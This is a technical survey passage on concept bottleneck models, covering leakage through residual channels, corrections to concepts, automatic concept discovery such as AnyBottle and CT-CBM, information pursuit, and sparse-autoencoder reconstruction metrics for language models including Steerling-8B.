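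Large weights on the concepts are weaker evidence that the concepts decide the prediction. Five concepts with values between 0 and 1 and weights of 2 can add at most 10 to a species' score, whereas 500 unnamed units that each contribute 0.05 add 25. The unnamed units also have no fixed range, so a small weight on a large value can matter more than a large weight on a concept.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that the two conditions also do not guarantee that corrections help. For example, two equally common species might differ only in whether the wing is black. The encoder gets the colour wrong exactly when the bird is over water, which happens equally often for both species, and the channel records whether the bird is over water. A label predictor that reverses the encoder's colour over water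 is always right. Both conditions hold exactly, because the true wing colour determines the species and its unit carries the full 1 bit once the channel is known. But if a user corrects the wing colour of a bird over water, the predictor reverses the correct value and names the wrong species.

L_int would penalise this predictor for giving wrong answers after correction. But L_int only covers the case where the user corrects every concept, and few users would check them all. Verghese and colleagues tested partial corrections on 80 sets of 50 bird attributes, using 512 random orders of correction. With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average loss, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss rose above its starting value at some point.

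Adding a penalty for any single correction that makes the prediction worse reduced the share to 51.4%. The harm was usually small. The largest rise in loss averaged 0.0054 without the penalty and 0.0004 with it. Concept sets that left out more information about the species tended to cause more harm.

### Ways to build the channel

A concept embedding model (CEM) puts the extra information inside the concepts' own representations. For each concept, it computes two lists of numbers from the image, c⁺(x) for presence and c⁻(x) for absence. The label predictor receives the mixture

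p̂·c⁺(x) + (1 − p̂)·c⁻(x),

where p̂ is the predicted probability of the concept. With 16 numbers per list, 22 concepts give the predictor 352 numbers. If a user confirms that a concept is present, p̂ becomes 1 and the predictor receives c⁺(x). This list still depends on the image, so the unnamed information survives the correction. During training, the model receives the true value of each concept with a probability of 0.25, which has much the same effect as L_int.

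Another design adds the channel after the concept model is finished. A post-hoc bottleneck takes the activations of a trained network, scores them against concept directions and fits a linear classifier to the scores. Its residual version then fits a second predictor directly to the activations and adds the two outputs. Developers can switch off the second predictor to see how well the concept classifier performs alone.

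*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) compared these designs on the birds, using 22 concepts, and on 50 kinds of animal, using 9 of their 85 concepts.

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 71.4% | 89.3% |
| Jointly trained soft bottleneck | 56.5% | 76.3% |
| Hybrid | 72.1% | 89.4% |
| CEM | 74.4% | 90.1% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 48.9% | 75.8% |
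| Post-hoc bottleneck with residual | 70.7% | 89.6% |

Every model with a channel came within a point of the black box's accuracy or exceeded it. The residual predictor raised the post-hoc bottleneck's accuracy by about 22 points on birds and 14 on animals. But both post-hoc models scored bird concepts poorly. Their scores ranked pairs of images correctly only about 62% of the time, compared with 88% or more for the soft bottleneck, the hybrid and CEM. A user would learn little from these scores, even if the final answers were accurate.

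None of these designs directly prevents the channel from repeating the concepts. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola et al., 2023) compares three ways to discourage this. Two remove correlations between the concepts and the channel. The third penalises an estimated upper bound on their mutual information, I(C;R), which also covers dependence that doesn't show up as correlation. The label predictor learns from true concept values, and label errors update the channel but not the concept encoder.

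The group developed the third method further in *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2026). They found that concepts and channel overlapped significantly in standard models on five datasets, including the birds and the knee X-rays. Penalising mutual information between the two made the models rely on their concepts again and respond more reliably to corrections, without reducing accuracy.

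Marcou and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach. They let the channel depend on the concepts, but update it whenever a user corrects one. Their model treats the concept scores z_c and the channel values z_r as jointly normal, so after a correction the expected channel values are

μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c),

where μ_r and μ_c are the values predicted from the image and the matrices Σ hold the variances and covariances. For example, if a concept score has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with a channel value, raising the score by 2 raises the expected channel value by 1. In the example of the birds over water, the channel could then change along with the wing colour, provided the model had learned that the two vary together.

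With 20 channel values and L_int, this model identified 68.2% of the birds from 22 concepts. Two strict models identified 47.9% and 49.0%, while CEM and the black box each identified 64.8%. L_int was still necessary when the channel was updated, since corrections had almost no effect on accuracy with 500 channel values and no L_int.

### When the images change

A channel can also make corrections less effective on unfamiliar images. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added black and white specks to test photographs. When they corrected every concept in a strict model, it was equally accurate on noisy and clean images, because its label predictor no longer received anything from the image. CEM remained much less accurate on the noisy images even with every concept corrected, because its lists of numbers still came from the damaged image. The researchers call this leakage poisoning and propose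 that a corrected model should be at least as accurate as the best rule based only on the corrected concepts.

Their own model, MixCEM, gives each concept a list of numbers that is the same for every image, and adds an image-dependent list multiplied by 1 − H(p̂), where p̂ is the concept's predicted probability and H(p̂) is its entropy in bits. The multiplier is 0.92 when p̂ is 0.99 and 0.03 when p̂ is 0.6, so the channel fades when the encoder is unsure, as it often is on damaged images. On clean images, MixCEM matched CEM's accuracy on birds and was 1.4 points less accurate on animals. After corrections on noisy images, it did much better than CEM, especially on the animals with nine concepts. The channel would not fade if a change misled the encoder without making it less confident.

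The channel may also carry shortcuts, such as a background that often appears with a species. When Koh and colleagues shuffled the backgrounds of the bird photographs, strict bottlenecks made fewer errors than a standard network. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the concern but treats shortcuts as a general weakness of neural networks rather than a fault of leakage. That is a fair account of where shortcuts come from, but the strict concept layer gave some protection against them, and the channel can remove it by letting the background influence the label directly again.

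### Explaining the task or explaining the prediction

The most persistent objection to an unnamed channel is that a person who reads the concept scores cannot see what the channel contributed. Two birds may have identical scores and receive different labels, with no named reason for the difference. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with an incomplete concept set also gives only a partial explanation, and is less accurate. On this view, the hybrid explains as much as the strict model does.

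The reply is correct about the task, since neither model's concepts account for everything that distinguishes the species, but it does not hold for an individual prediction. In a strict model with hard concepts, the predicted profile fully determines the answer, so a doctor could trace a mistake through the label predictor's calculation to the concept responsible. In a hybrid, the mistake may come from the unnamed channel, where the doctor has no named concepts to check.

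Strict models with soft concepts do not fully meet this standard either. Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, searched for tiny changes to an image that would alter a plain bottleneck's label but none of its concept predictions, and found them for 57.4% of the bird photographs. They also built models with a connection that bypasses the concept layer, purely to improve accuracy. These generally outperformed both standard networks and plain bottlenecks, particularly when training data were scarce.

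Whether to add an unnamed channel depends on what the concepts are for. A hybrid trained with L_int may serve users better than a strict model if they mainly want accurate predictions that they can improve by correcting a few concepts, but it will not if they must be able to give all the reasons for a decision.

### Measuring what the channel contributes

With a linear label predictor, a developer can split each prediction exactly. The score for a class is

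Σ wᵢĉᵢ + Σ vⱼrⱼ + b,

so its lead over the runner-up is the sum of a concept part, a channel part and a constant. Suppose "crow" leads "raven" by 3, with −0.5 from the concepts, 3.5 from the channel and a constant of 0. The concepts alone would have chosen "raven", and a warning to that effect would tell the user more than the concept scores do. The channel's values should be measured from their average, because otherwise its part may include a constant that has nothing to do with the image.

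For other predictors, Zabounidis and colleagues suggest replacing either the concepts or the channel with those of a randomly chosen image and measuring how far accuracy falls. One of their datasets, CIFAR-100, has 100 equally common classes in 20 groups of five, and its only concepts are the groups. A predictor that knows only the group can reach at most 20% accuracy. The table compares two ideal channels that both raise accuracy to 100%.

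| What the channel holds | Accuracy with another image's concepts | Accuracy with another image's channel |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the five classes in the group | 5% | 20% |
| The class itself, so that the predictor ignores the concepts | 100% | 1% |

The concept set is equally incomplete in both rows, so the predictor's reliance on the channel does not measure completeness. What does is the information that the channel adds to the true concepts, I(Y;R|C). If the concepts and the channel together leave nothing out, the channel's share of the information about the label is

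I(Y;R|C) / I(Y;X) = 1 − I(C;Y) / I(Y;X),

which is one minus the completeness ratio of Havasi and colleagues. In CIFAR-100 the class has 6.64 bits and the group carries 4.32 of them, so the channel's share is 35% in both rows. The accuracy-based completeness score makes the concepts look much worse, at (0.20 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01) = 0.19.

A practical version of this test measures how much the channel adds when the concepts are already correct. In the experiments of Marcou and colleagues, the channel added about 20 points of accuracy on birds when the models predicted the concepts themselves, but only about 5 when they were given the true concepts (from 84.9% to just over 90%). Most of the channel's benefit on birds therefore came from making up for wrongly predicted concepts, which a better encoder could also do. On the animals with nine concepts, a model could reach at most 76.2% from the true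 concepts alone, while the model with a channel reached 91.8% before any corrections. At least 15 points of that accuracy depended on information missing from the concepts. Only new concepts could replace that information, and *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tries to extract them from the channel.

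## Concepts discovered until the accuracy gap closes

An unnamed channel can supply information that the concepts leave out, but users never learn what that information is. To identify it, *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* learns a vector for the missing information, then replaces the vector with the closest match from a bank of named candidates, though the bank may not contain a good match. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its candidates from the model's own features and names them only at the end. It adds concepts one at a time until a small bottleneck is about as accurate as a black-box model, called the teacher.

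### A dictionary without names

The candidates come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe activations as sums of recurring patterns. In AnyBottle, an image network first turns each patch of an image into a list of 512 numbers, z. The autoencoder has a dictionary of 8,192 directions, d₁ to d₈₁₉₂, and approximates each patch as

z ≈ Σ cⱼdⱼ,

where each cⱼ is zero or positive and only about 12 of them are above zero. Training adjusts the directions, and the encoder that computes the cⱼ, to bring the sum as close to z as possible. With so few directions available per patch, the most useful ones match patterns that recur in many images, such as fur or the rim of a wheel. Each direction is a candidate concept, and cⱼ measures how strongly it is present. For a whole image, AnyBottle keeps each concept's highest value on any patch.

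Stammer and colleagues trained the autoencoder on general web images and then fine-tuned a copy for each task. During fine-tuning, they gave the teacher the approximate activations instead of the originals and penalised any change in its predictions. This makes the dictionary more likely to keep the details that the teacher uses.

### Explaining the remainder

Each round starts with a linear regression that predicts the teacher's output for each class from the current concepts and a constant. The remainder, R, is the part of these outputs that the regression cannot explain.

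AnyBottle then looks at the 200 images with the largest remainders. For each one, it finds the patches that matter to the teacher but not to the current bottleneck. The concepts most active on those patches form a shortlist of up to 30, and each receives the score

sⱼ = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖,

where cⱼ now stands for the list of concept j's values across all images. The score is high if the concept is active mainly where the current fit errs in the same direction. AnyBottle adds the highest-scoring concept, retrains a linear classifier on the enlarged set and starts the next round.

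Suppose the teacher's output for "chainsaw" is 5 for two photographs and 1 for two others. With no concepts, the best fit is the average, 3, which leaves remainders of 2, 2, −2 and −2. A concept with values of 1, 1, 0 and 0 scores 4/√2 = 2.83. One active only on the first photograph scores 2, and one equally active on all four scores 0. AnyBottle adds the concept that scores 2.83, and the fit 1 + 4c, where c is the concept's value, reproduces the teacher's outputs exactly.

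On a dataset of ten kinds of object that are easy to tell apart, the 11th round added a concept for toothed chains, which improved recognition of chainsaws. The 15th round added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

The loop stops when the bottleneck's accuracy on validation images is within 0.1 percentage points of the teacher's. It also stops if no useful candidates remain, progress stalls or it reaches a limit on rounds. Stammer and colleagues then train a final linear classifier on the true labels, so the bottleneck can be more accurate than its teacher.

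### How many concepts it takes

The table compares AnyBottle with a version that uses only yes-or-no concepts and one that picks concepts from the dictionary at random. Each cell gives the number of concepts, then the accuracy gap to the teacher in percentage points. Accuracy is the share of images classified correctly in each class, averaged across classes.

| Dataset | AnyBottle | Yes-or-no concepts | Random picks |
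|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object (Imagenette) | 34 / +0.3 | 90 / +0.1 | 185 / +0.2 |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 / −1.8 | 89 / +0.3 | 129 / −1.4 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 / −0.3 | 79 / −1.2 | 150 / −0.9 |
| 15 machines | 110 / +0.3 | 141 / −0.9 | 265 / +0.4 |
| 102 flowers | 166 / +1.1 | 335 / +0.7 | 231 / +1.0 |
| 7 types of skin lesion (ISIC-7) | 447 / −2.2 | 465 / −4.6 | 428 / −11.7 |

AnyBottle matches or nearly matches its teacher on four datasets and falls about two points short on the dog breeds and the skin lesions. Randomly picked concepts also come within 1.5 points of the teacher on every dataset except the skin lesions, but more of them are needed, so AnyBottle's selection mainly shortens the list. A closed gap is therefore weak evidence that the method has found the right concepts, as it was for the bottlenecks built from random words.

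Some concepts may also be close to class labels. On the four datasets other than the objects and the dogs, AnyBottle starts with one concept per class, chosen because it is specific to that class. These starting concepts could make up 102 of the 166 for the flowers, although a petal shape found in only one species would still be a real concept.

The skin lesions are the hardest case. AnyBottle needs 135 concepts to reach 90% of its own final accuracy on them, and Stammer and colleagues attribute this to difficult, unbalanced classes and a weak teacher. The dictionary also limits accuracy. Without fine-tuning, the gap was 12.4 points because the loop cannot add concepts that the dictionary lacks.

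The text experiments show what happens when the teacher is poor. The tasks were sorting news into four topics (AG News) and identifying the role of a sentence in a medical abstract, such as "methods" or "results" (PubMed). The teacher was either a small network trained on a language model's activations or a language model that was just prompted for the answer.

| Task and teacher | Teacher | AnyBottle | Concepts | Classifier using the whole dictionary |
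|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, trained network | 90.5% | 90.4% | 94 | 90.4% |
| PubMed, trained network | 76.1% | 76.0% | 100 | 73.6% |
| AG News, prompted model | 69.7% | 70.5% | 30 | 88.3% |
| PubMed, prompted model | 27.9% | 43.8% | 23 | 70.9% |

In the last row, AnyBottle is 16 points more accurate than its teacher but 27 points less accurate than a classifier that uses every concept in the same dictionary. Its 23 concepts are therefore far from complete for the task, even though they are more than complete when measured against the teacher. A good score against the teacher is informative only if the teacher is good. If the teacher relies on a shortcut, such as a background, the loop will also tend to select concepts that reproduce the shortcut.

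### Stopping when a residual branch no longer helps

CT-CBM, a method for text classifiers, uses a residual channel to determine when the list of concepts is long enough. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) first prompt a small language model to list the topics in each text. An algorithm then groups similar topics, and the language model names each group. For example, "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" are grouped under "supernatural entities".

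CT-CBM ranks each candidate concept by its importance to the original classifier multiplied by how reliably it can be detected in the classifier's activations. It starts with enough concepts to cover at least 99% of the training texts and adds more each round, training one bottleneck with only the concepts and another with an extra unnamed branch. When the first reaches 95% of the second's accuracy, CT-CBM stops adding concepts and discards the branch.

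The table gives results for BERT, a widely used language model. The candidate concepts in these tests came from an earlier method, and a language model judged whether each concept appeared in each text. The last column is an F1 score, which is high only if the bottleneck finds most of the texts that contain a concept and raises few false alarms.

| Dataset | Black box | CT-CBM | Concepts | Concept detection (F1) |
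|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0% | 90.6% | 12 | 74.5 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 99.4% | 99.5% | 18 | 92.9 |
| Ledgar (legal clauses) | 95.6% | 96.1% | 13 | 80.2 |
| Film genres | 91.7% | 92.7% | 14 | 84.5 |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7% | 56.7% | 15 | 62.3 |

A gap of six points remains on the medical abstracts. If test accuracy was close to the accuracy that the stopping rule used, the version with the branch reached at most 56.7/0.95 = 59.7%, so it also fell short of the black box. This may be because training penalised large weights in the branch, which limits what it can add.

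Even with a stronger branch, the rule would have another weakness, because it tests whether the input adds anything to the predicted concept scores, not to the true concepts. Bhan and colleagues trained the concept scores jointly with the label predictor, and joint training allowed a single knee X-ray concept to predict the label nearly as well as ten. If the scores leak enough, the branch stops helping while the named concepts are still insufficient. Leakage may partly explain why CT-CBM needs only 12 concepts on AG News while AnyBottle needs 94.

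### Asking the most informative question first

Both methods build a single list of concepts and use it for every input. *Interpretable by Design* (Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues, 2022) instead starts from a given list and chooses concepts from it separately for each input. It treats each concept as a question about the input, and defines a set of questions as sufficient when I(Y;X|C) = 0.

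Their method, information pursuit, builds on a 1996 algorithm by Geman and Jedynak. It first asks the question q with the highest I(q(X);Y). After each answer it asks the question with the highest

I(q(X);Y | answers so far),

and it stops when one label is likely enough or when the remaining questions add almost nothing.

Suppose half of all photographs show bedrooms, a quarter bathrooms, an eighth kitchens and an eighth living rooms. The questions are whether there is a bed, a bath or an oven, and each object appears only in its own kind of room. The bed question gives 1 bit of information about the label, compared with 0.81 for the bath and 0.54 for the oven, so it comes first. If the answer is no, the bath question then gives 1 bit and the oven question 0.81.

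| Room | Share | Answers | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 1/2 | bed: yes | 1 |
| Bathroom | 1/4 | bed: no; bath: yes | 2 |
| Kitchen | 1/8 | bed: no; bath: no; oven: yes | 3 |
| Living room | 1/8 | bed: no; bath: no; oven: no | 3 |

The average is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 3 = 1.75 questions, whereas an ordinary bottleneck would use all three concepts every time. The label's entropy is also 1.75 bits, so no set of yes-or-no questions could have a lower average. Chattopadhyay and colleagues proved that if the input determines the label and every yes-or-no question about the label is available, the average is at most one question above the entropy. They have no such guarantee for a fixed list of questions that people can understand.

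Choosing one question at a time can also miss questions that are informative only together. For the hall light with two switches, each switch position alone carries 0 bits of information about the light, so a simple version of the method would stop before asking anything. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore make the method ask a few more questions before stopping. A light controlled by m switches needs m − 1 extra questions, so one is enough for two switches. AnyBottle's linear fit would also give both switches a score of 0.

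With 312 bird attributes available as questions, the method used an average of 14.7 per photograph. It identified a great crested flycatcher after nine. The first five answers, including a yellow belly but no yellow throat, left four likely species. The sixth question ruled out two with black breasts, and the seventh ruled out the tropical kingbird, which has a greyish back. For news items, each question was whether a particular word occurred in the text. Finding the topic took about 199 questions on average because nearly all the answers were no.

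| Task | Information pursuit | All the questions | Black box given the answers | Black box given the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 76.8% | 76.3% | 82.7% |
| News topics | 71.2% | 71.7% | 71.5% | 86.5% |

Stopping early lowers accuracy by at most half a point. Replacing the input with answers lowers it more, for different reasons in the two tasks. The true bird attributes identify every species, so the six-point loss must come from wrongly predicted answers or from how the models learned to use them. In the news task, the questions ignore word order and so leave out information. The black box also learned from far more text, which may explain some of the 15-point gap.

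AnyBottle can also vary the number of concepts it uses. Its final classifier learns to predict from the first few concepts as well as from all of them, and it can stop once it is confident. It was more than 90% confident after two concepts for a gorilla and three for a boxer dog, but needed 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear. AnyBottle uses the concepts in the same order for every image, whereas in information pursuit each answer can change the next question.

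Information pursuit does not fill gaps in a list of questions, so whoever writes the questions still has to make sure they are sufficient. *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (2023) assumes that they are, and *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) describes sufficiency as a desired property of the list.

### Naming what the search found

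With AnyBottle, people don't have to do that task, because its concepts are fragments of the features that the teacher receives. But people then have to work out what the fragments mean. Tapli and colleagues describe an earlier method, Discover-then-Name, which gives each dictionary direction the phrase with the closest embedding.

*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) uses a multimodal language model to describe the images in which a direction is most active. A language model turns the descriptions into candidate names and scores them, and the method discards names for things that are not visible or are part of the background. It then rebuilds each image's embedding as a weighted sum of a few of the names' text embeddings and discards the remainder. Average accuracy across 11 datasets was 87.0%, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier on the full embedding. On skin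 lesions it was 81.4%, compared with 83.2%. The predictions depend on the names, so poor names can reduce accuracy, although random words can also span the embedding space.

In AnyBottle, a concept's name has no effect on accuracy. Stammer and colleagues leave the naming to an AI agent called MAIA, which designs its own experiments. It can generate an image or edit one, for example by changing an object's colour, and then check whether the concept is still active. After at most 25 rounds, it gives a label, a description and its confidence. This is feasible for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands.

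The tests of these names are limited. For images, Stammer and colleagues measured whether the pictures that most activate a concept resemble one another, which does not show whether the name is right. For text, a language model wrote a one-sentence description of each concept from the documents where it was most active. The same model then used only that description to predict how active the concept would be in 20 other documents, half of them strong examples and half weak or negative ones. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.47 for AG News and 0.53 for PubMed with the trained teachers, and 0.09 and 0.15 with the prompted teachers. Even the better descriptions left much of the concepts' activity unexplained, although the contrast between strong and weak examples should have made it easier to predict.

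Stammer and colleagues found one faulty name themselves. MAIA had called a concept "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the images that activated it seemed to show a chainsaw handle. The concept consistently picked out mechanical parts with handles, and the name covered only some of them.

A model can be accurate even when a unit's name is wrong. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of chainsaws and golf balls, and a unit U is 1 for every chainsaw and 0 for every golf ball. The unit is sufficient, so I(Y;X|U) = 0. Now suppose the unit is named "fuel nozzle", and let N be the correct answer to whether a photograph shows a fuel nozzle. N is no for every photograph, so I(Y;X|N) = 1 bit. The model is still 100% accurate, but its explanation is false to a user who reads the name. If the user sees a chainsaw with no fuel nozzle and corrects the score to 0, the model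 answers "golf ball".

The model now contains the information that a list of human concepts would have left out, but the user's understanding of the model still lacks it. The idea of leakage also applies only once a unit has a name, because an unnamed unit has no true values to compare it with. Any information a named unit carries beyond the named property counts as leakage.

Names assigned before training can mislead in the same way. In one of CT-CBM's examples, replacing the word "stock" with "man" changed a news item's predicted topic from business to sport, and the active concept changed from "Financial terms related to money" to "Acronyms/initials". Bhan and colleagues conclude that the model misunderstood the concept. Alternatively, the unit may have learned something related to sport, so that its label no longer described it. The F1 scores cannot show which explanation is right because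 they measure the units' agreement with a language model's annotations, not with human judgements.

The concept names for the skin lesions give reason for caution. Five concepts drawn at random included one named "thin dark body hairs on pale skin" and another for the fine texture of normal skin, and the images that activated them varied considerably. Neither concept is on the dermatologists' seven-point checklist. They might be harmless context, accidental clues to the diagnosis, or poor descriptions of something useful, and the accuracy figures are consistent with all three. Stammer and colleagues recommend that people review the names before using such a model for consequential decisions, which is manageable for the 34 concepts of the simplest dataset but harder for the 447 in the skin-lesion model.

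## Language models forced through a dictionary of concepts

AnyBottle and CT-CBM look for the concepts needed to answer one fixed question, such as which flower a photograph shows. A language model instead predicts how a text continues, whether that text is a recipe, a contract or a computer program. At each step it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary.

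Developers train language models with logarithmic loss, measured in nats and averaged over many tokens. If X is the text so far and Y is the next token, restricting a predictor to the concepts C again raises the lowest achievable loss by I(Y;X|C), even where accuracy stays the same.

### The substitution test

Researchers often break down an existing language model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that supplies AnyBottle's candidate concepts. To test what the autoencoder's dictionary leaves out, they replace each token's activations at a chosen layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, let the remaining layers finish the prediction, and measure how much the loss rises.

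A common way to report the result is the loss recovered, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines as

loss recovered = 1 − (L_rec − L) / (L_zero − L).

Here L is the intact model's loss, L_rec is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations at that point, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace them. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an all-zero reconstruction scores 0%. If the three losses are 2.0, 2.2 and 12 nats, the score is 1 − 0.2/10 = 98%.

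The score is so high partly because a loss of 12 is a very poor baseline. Giving the same probability to each of 100,000 tokens produces a loss of ln 100,000 = 11.5 and a score of 5%. A predictor that used only how common each token is might have a loss of 7 and score 50%.

The baseline also depends on where the replacement takes place. Zeros are especially damaging in the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Removing the output of a single layer might raise the loss only from 2.0 to 2.5. A reconstruction of that output with a loss of 2.2 would then score 60%, although it harms the predictions as much as the one that scored 98%. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, avoids this problem by using the plain rise in loss as its main measure.

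### What 98% can hide

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed measuring the damage by how much pretraining compute a model would need to reach the same loss, which is more meaningful than the percentage of loss recovered. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million directions on activations from GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Inserting its reconstructions gave a loss recovered of 98.2%, but the resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

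Both figures describe the same loss, but they differ so much because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary language models of many sizes and found that the best achievable loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.060. On that curve, reaching a loss of 2.2 takes (2.0/2.2)^(1/0.060) = 20% of the compute needed to reach 2.0. The table applies the same calculation to other losses, with 12 as the baseline for loss recovered.

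| Loss | Loss recovered | Compute needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (intact) | 100% | 100% |
| 2.1 | 99% | 44% |
| 2.2 | 98% | 20% |
| 2.3 | 97% | 10% |
| 2.5 | 95% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 90% | 0.1% |

A separate model trained with a thousandth of the compute would thus score about 90% without reconstructing anything. The exact percentages depend on the curve used, and Madsen and colleagues fitted theirs to models far smaller than GPT-4.

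Later researchers have not settled on one scale. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, still defines loss recovered with zeros as the baseline, but treats a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient. *SharedSAE* (2026) replaces the activations with their average instead of zeros, which is usually a harder baseline to beat. If the average gave a loss of 7 in the example, the score would fall from 98% to 96%. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) describes values close to 1.0 as "near-lossless reconstruction". GPT-4's 98.2% would not fit that description on the compute scale.

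*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites the 10% figure as evidence that the loss of accuracy is still large, and tries to reduce it by changing the language model. The method leaves the autoencoder fixed and trains small corrections to the model's weights, so that its predictions using the autoencoder's reconstruction match its original predictions. According to a summary by IAIFI, a research institute, this takes 15 million tokens of training and adjusts at most 3% of the parameters.

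Such training cannot restore information that the reconstruction lacks, by the data processing inequality. If it lowers the loss, the later layers must have been making poor use of information that the reconstruction kept. The substitution test measures the combined effect of missing information and poor use of what remains, just as a concept bottleneck's accuracy depends on both its concepts and its label predictor. The adapted model is also no longer quite the model that the autoencoder was meant to explain.

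### The part that the dictionary misses

A larger dictionary reconstructs activations better, but perhaps only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the reconstruction error, scaled so that always predicting the average activations gives an error of 1. As the number of directions in the dictionary grows without limit, the formula approaches an error of 0.20 with 32 directions active per token and 0.18 with 128.

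They suggest that some of the remaining error may be unstructured noise in the activations, which is hard to compress into a dictionary. However, the limit is an extrapolation. As they point out, an infinitely large dictionary could have a direction for every possible activation and reconstruct everything with one active direction per token, but it would then be a lookup table with no useful structure.

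In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and Smith (2024) studied a sparse autoencoder's error, the original activation x minus its reconstruction x̂. They found that a linear function of x could predict about half of this error and more than 90% of the variation in its size, so x can be used to identify which tokens the autoencoder will reconstruct badly.

Missing concepts would produce errors of this kind. If an activation x is the sum of perpendicular "French" and "recipe" directions, and the dictionary has only "French", the error is the "recipe" part. A linear function can recover it by measuring how far x extends in the "recipe" direction. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which trains autoencoders on text from a single field, hypothesizes that unlearned linear features account for a significant part of the error.

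But a linearly predictable error doesn't prove that the dictionary is missing concepts. If every reconstruction were the original activation x shrunk by 10%, the error would be 0.1x, which is perfectly predictable from x even with a complete dictionary. *Resurrecting the Salmon* measures this kind of shrinkage separately.

Engels and Smith found that the other half of the error contained fewer unlearned features, and that autoencoders trained on it performed worse. This half still accounted for a share of the rise in loss roughly proportional to its size. Choosing the concept values more carefully for each activation reduced it only very slightly, so a poor encoder is probably not the main cause. Using the outputs of autoencoders from earlier layers reduced it more. Larger dictionaries may therefore recover part of the missing information but leave much of the rest without a corresponding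 concept.

### A language model built around concepts

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, trained its 8-billion-parameter model Steerling-8B with a concept layer from the start, so the rest of the network could adapt to the concepts. Madsen and colleagues describe the finished system, which generates text in blocks of 64 tokens by filling in masked positions in any order within a block.

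The concept layer comes after the model's last ordinary layer, just before it scores the possible tokens. It splits the activations h for each token into three parts,

h = k̂ + û + ε,

where k̂ is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 named concepts, û is a weighted sum for 101,196 concepts that the model discovers during training, and ε is whatever remains. The last part is a residual channel. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts are active for each token. Scoring is linear, so the score for token y splits exactly, as in a hybrid with a linear label predictor:

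h·W_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y,

where W_y is a fixed list of weights for that token.

Language models extracted short tags from millions of documents, and Guide Labs merged these into the list of named concepts. A trained classifier, rather than people, then marked which concepts occur in each passage of about 1.2 trillion tokens of training text. In a pilot study, people saw words typical of a concept and rated from 1 to 5 how well possible names fitted them. Names from the language model averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 for the names of similar concepts. The discovered concepts have no names until someone examines them. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50.

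### Nine tenths of the score

To measure how much the model relies on its concepts, Madsen and colleagues compare the sizes of the three contributions to a token's score, ignoring their signs:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|).

This share averaged 87.6% before Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions and 89.3% afterwards, with the residual making up the rest. The formula combines both kinds of concept, so a high share could come mostly from the discovered ones.

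These figures do not show that the concepts are sufficient. The residual is defined as ε = h − k̂ − û, so adding the three parts always gives back the original activations h. Any list of concepts would therefore leave a trained network's predictions unchanged as long as the residual stayed in place.

A small residual can also determine the answer. If the concepts give both "Paris" and "London" a score of 9, and the residual adds 1 to "Paris" and nothing to "London", then 90% of the score for "Paris" comes from concepts, but "Paris" wins only because of the residual. The measure also ignores signs, so concepts that cancel each other out can raise the concepts' share. Contributions of 8 from the named concepts, −6 from the discovered ones and 1 from the residual give a share of 14/15 = 93%, although the residual supplies a third of the total score of 3.

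A forum post about the model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the concern that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. If a user lowers a concept's value and leaves the residual ε unchanged, the scores change by exactly the concept's stated contribution. But if the model recalculates ε, the residual cancels that change and the scores stay the same.

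Guide Labs tested whether a concept's direction affects the model's text by adding it to the activations in earlier layers. A language model then rated how strongly the resulting text expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. Across 72 random concepts, the average rating was 0.03 with no intervention, 0.91 when the prompt named the concept, and 1.07 when the direction was added. Before further training, about a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, no matter how strongly the researchers added them. After further training that included such interventions, the average rose to 1.25. These results are evidence that the directions influence the text as intended, but they do not measure what the concept set leaves out.

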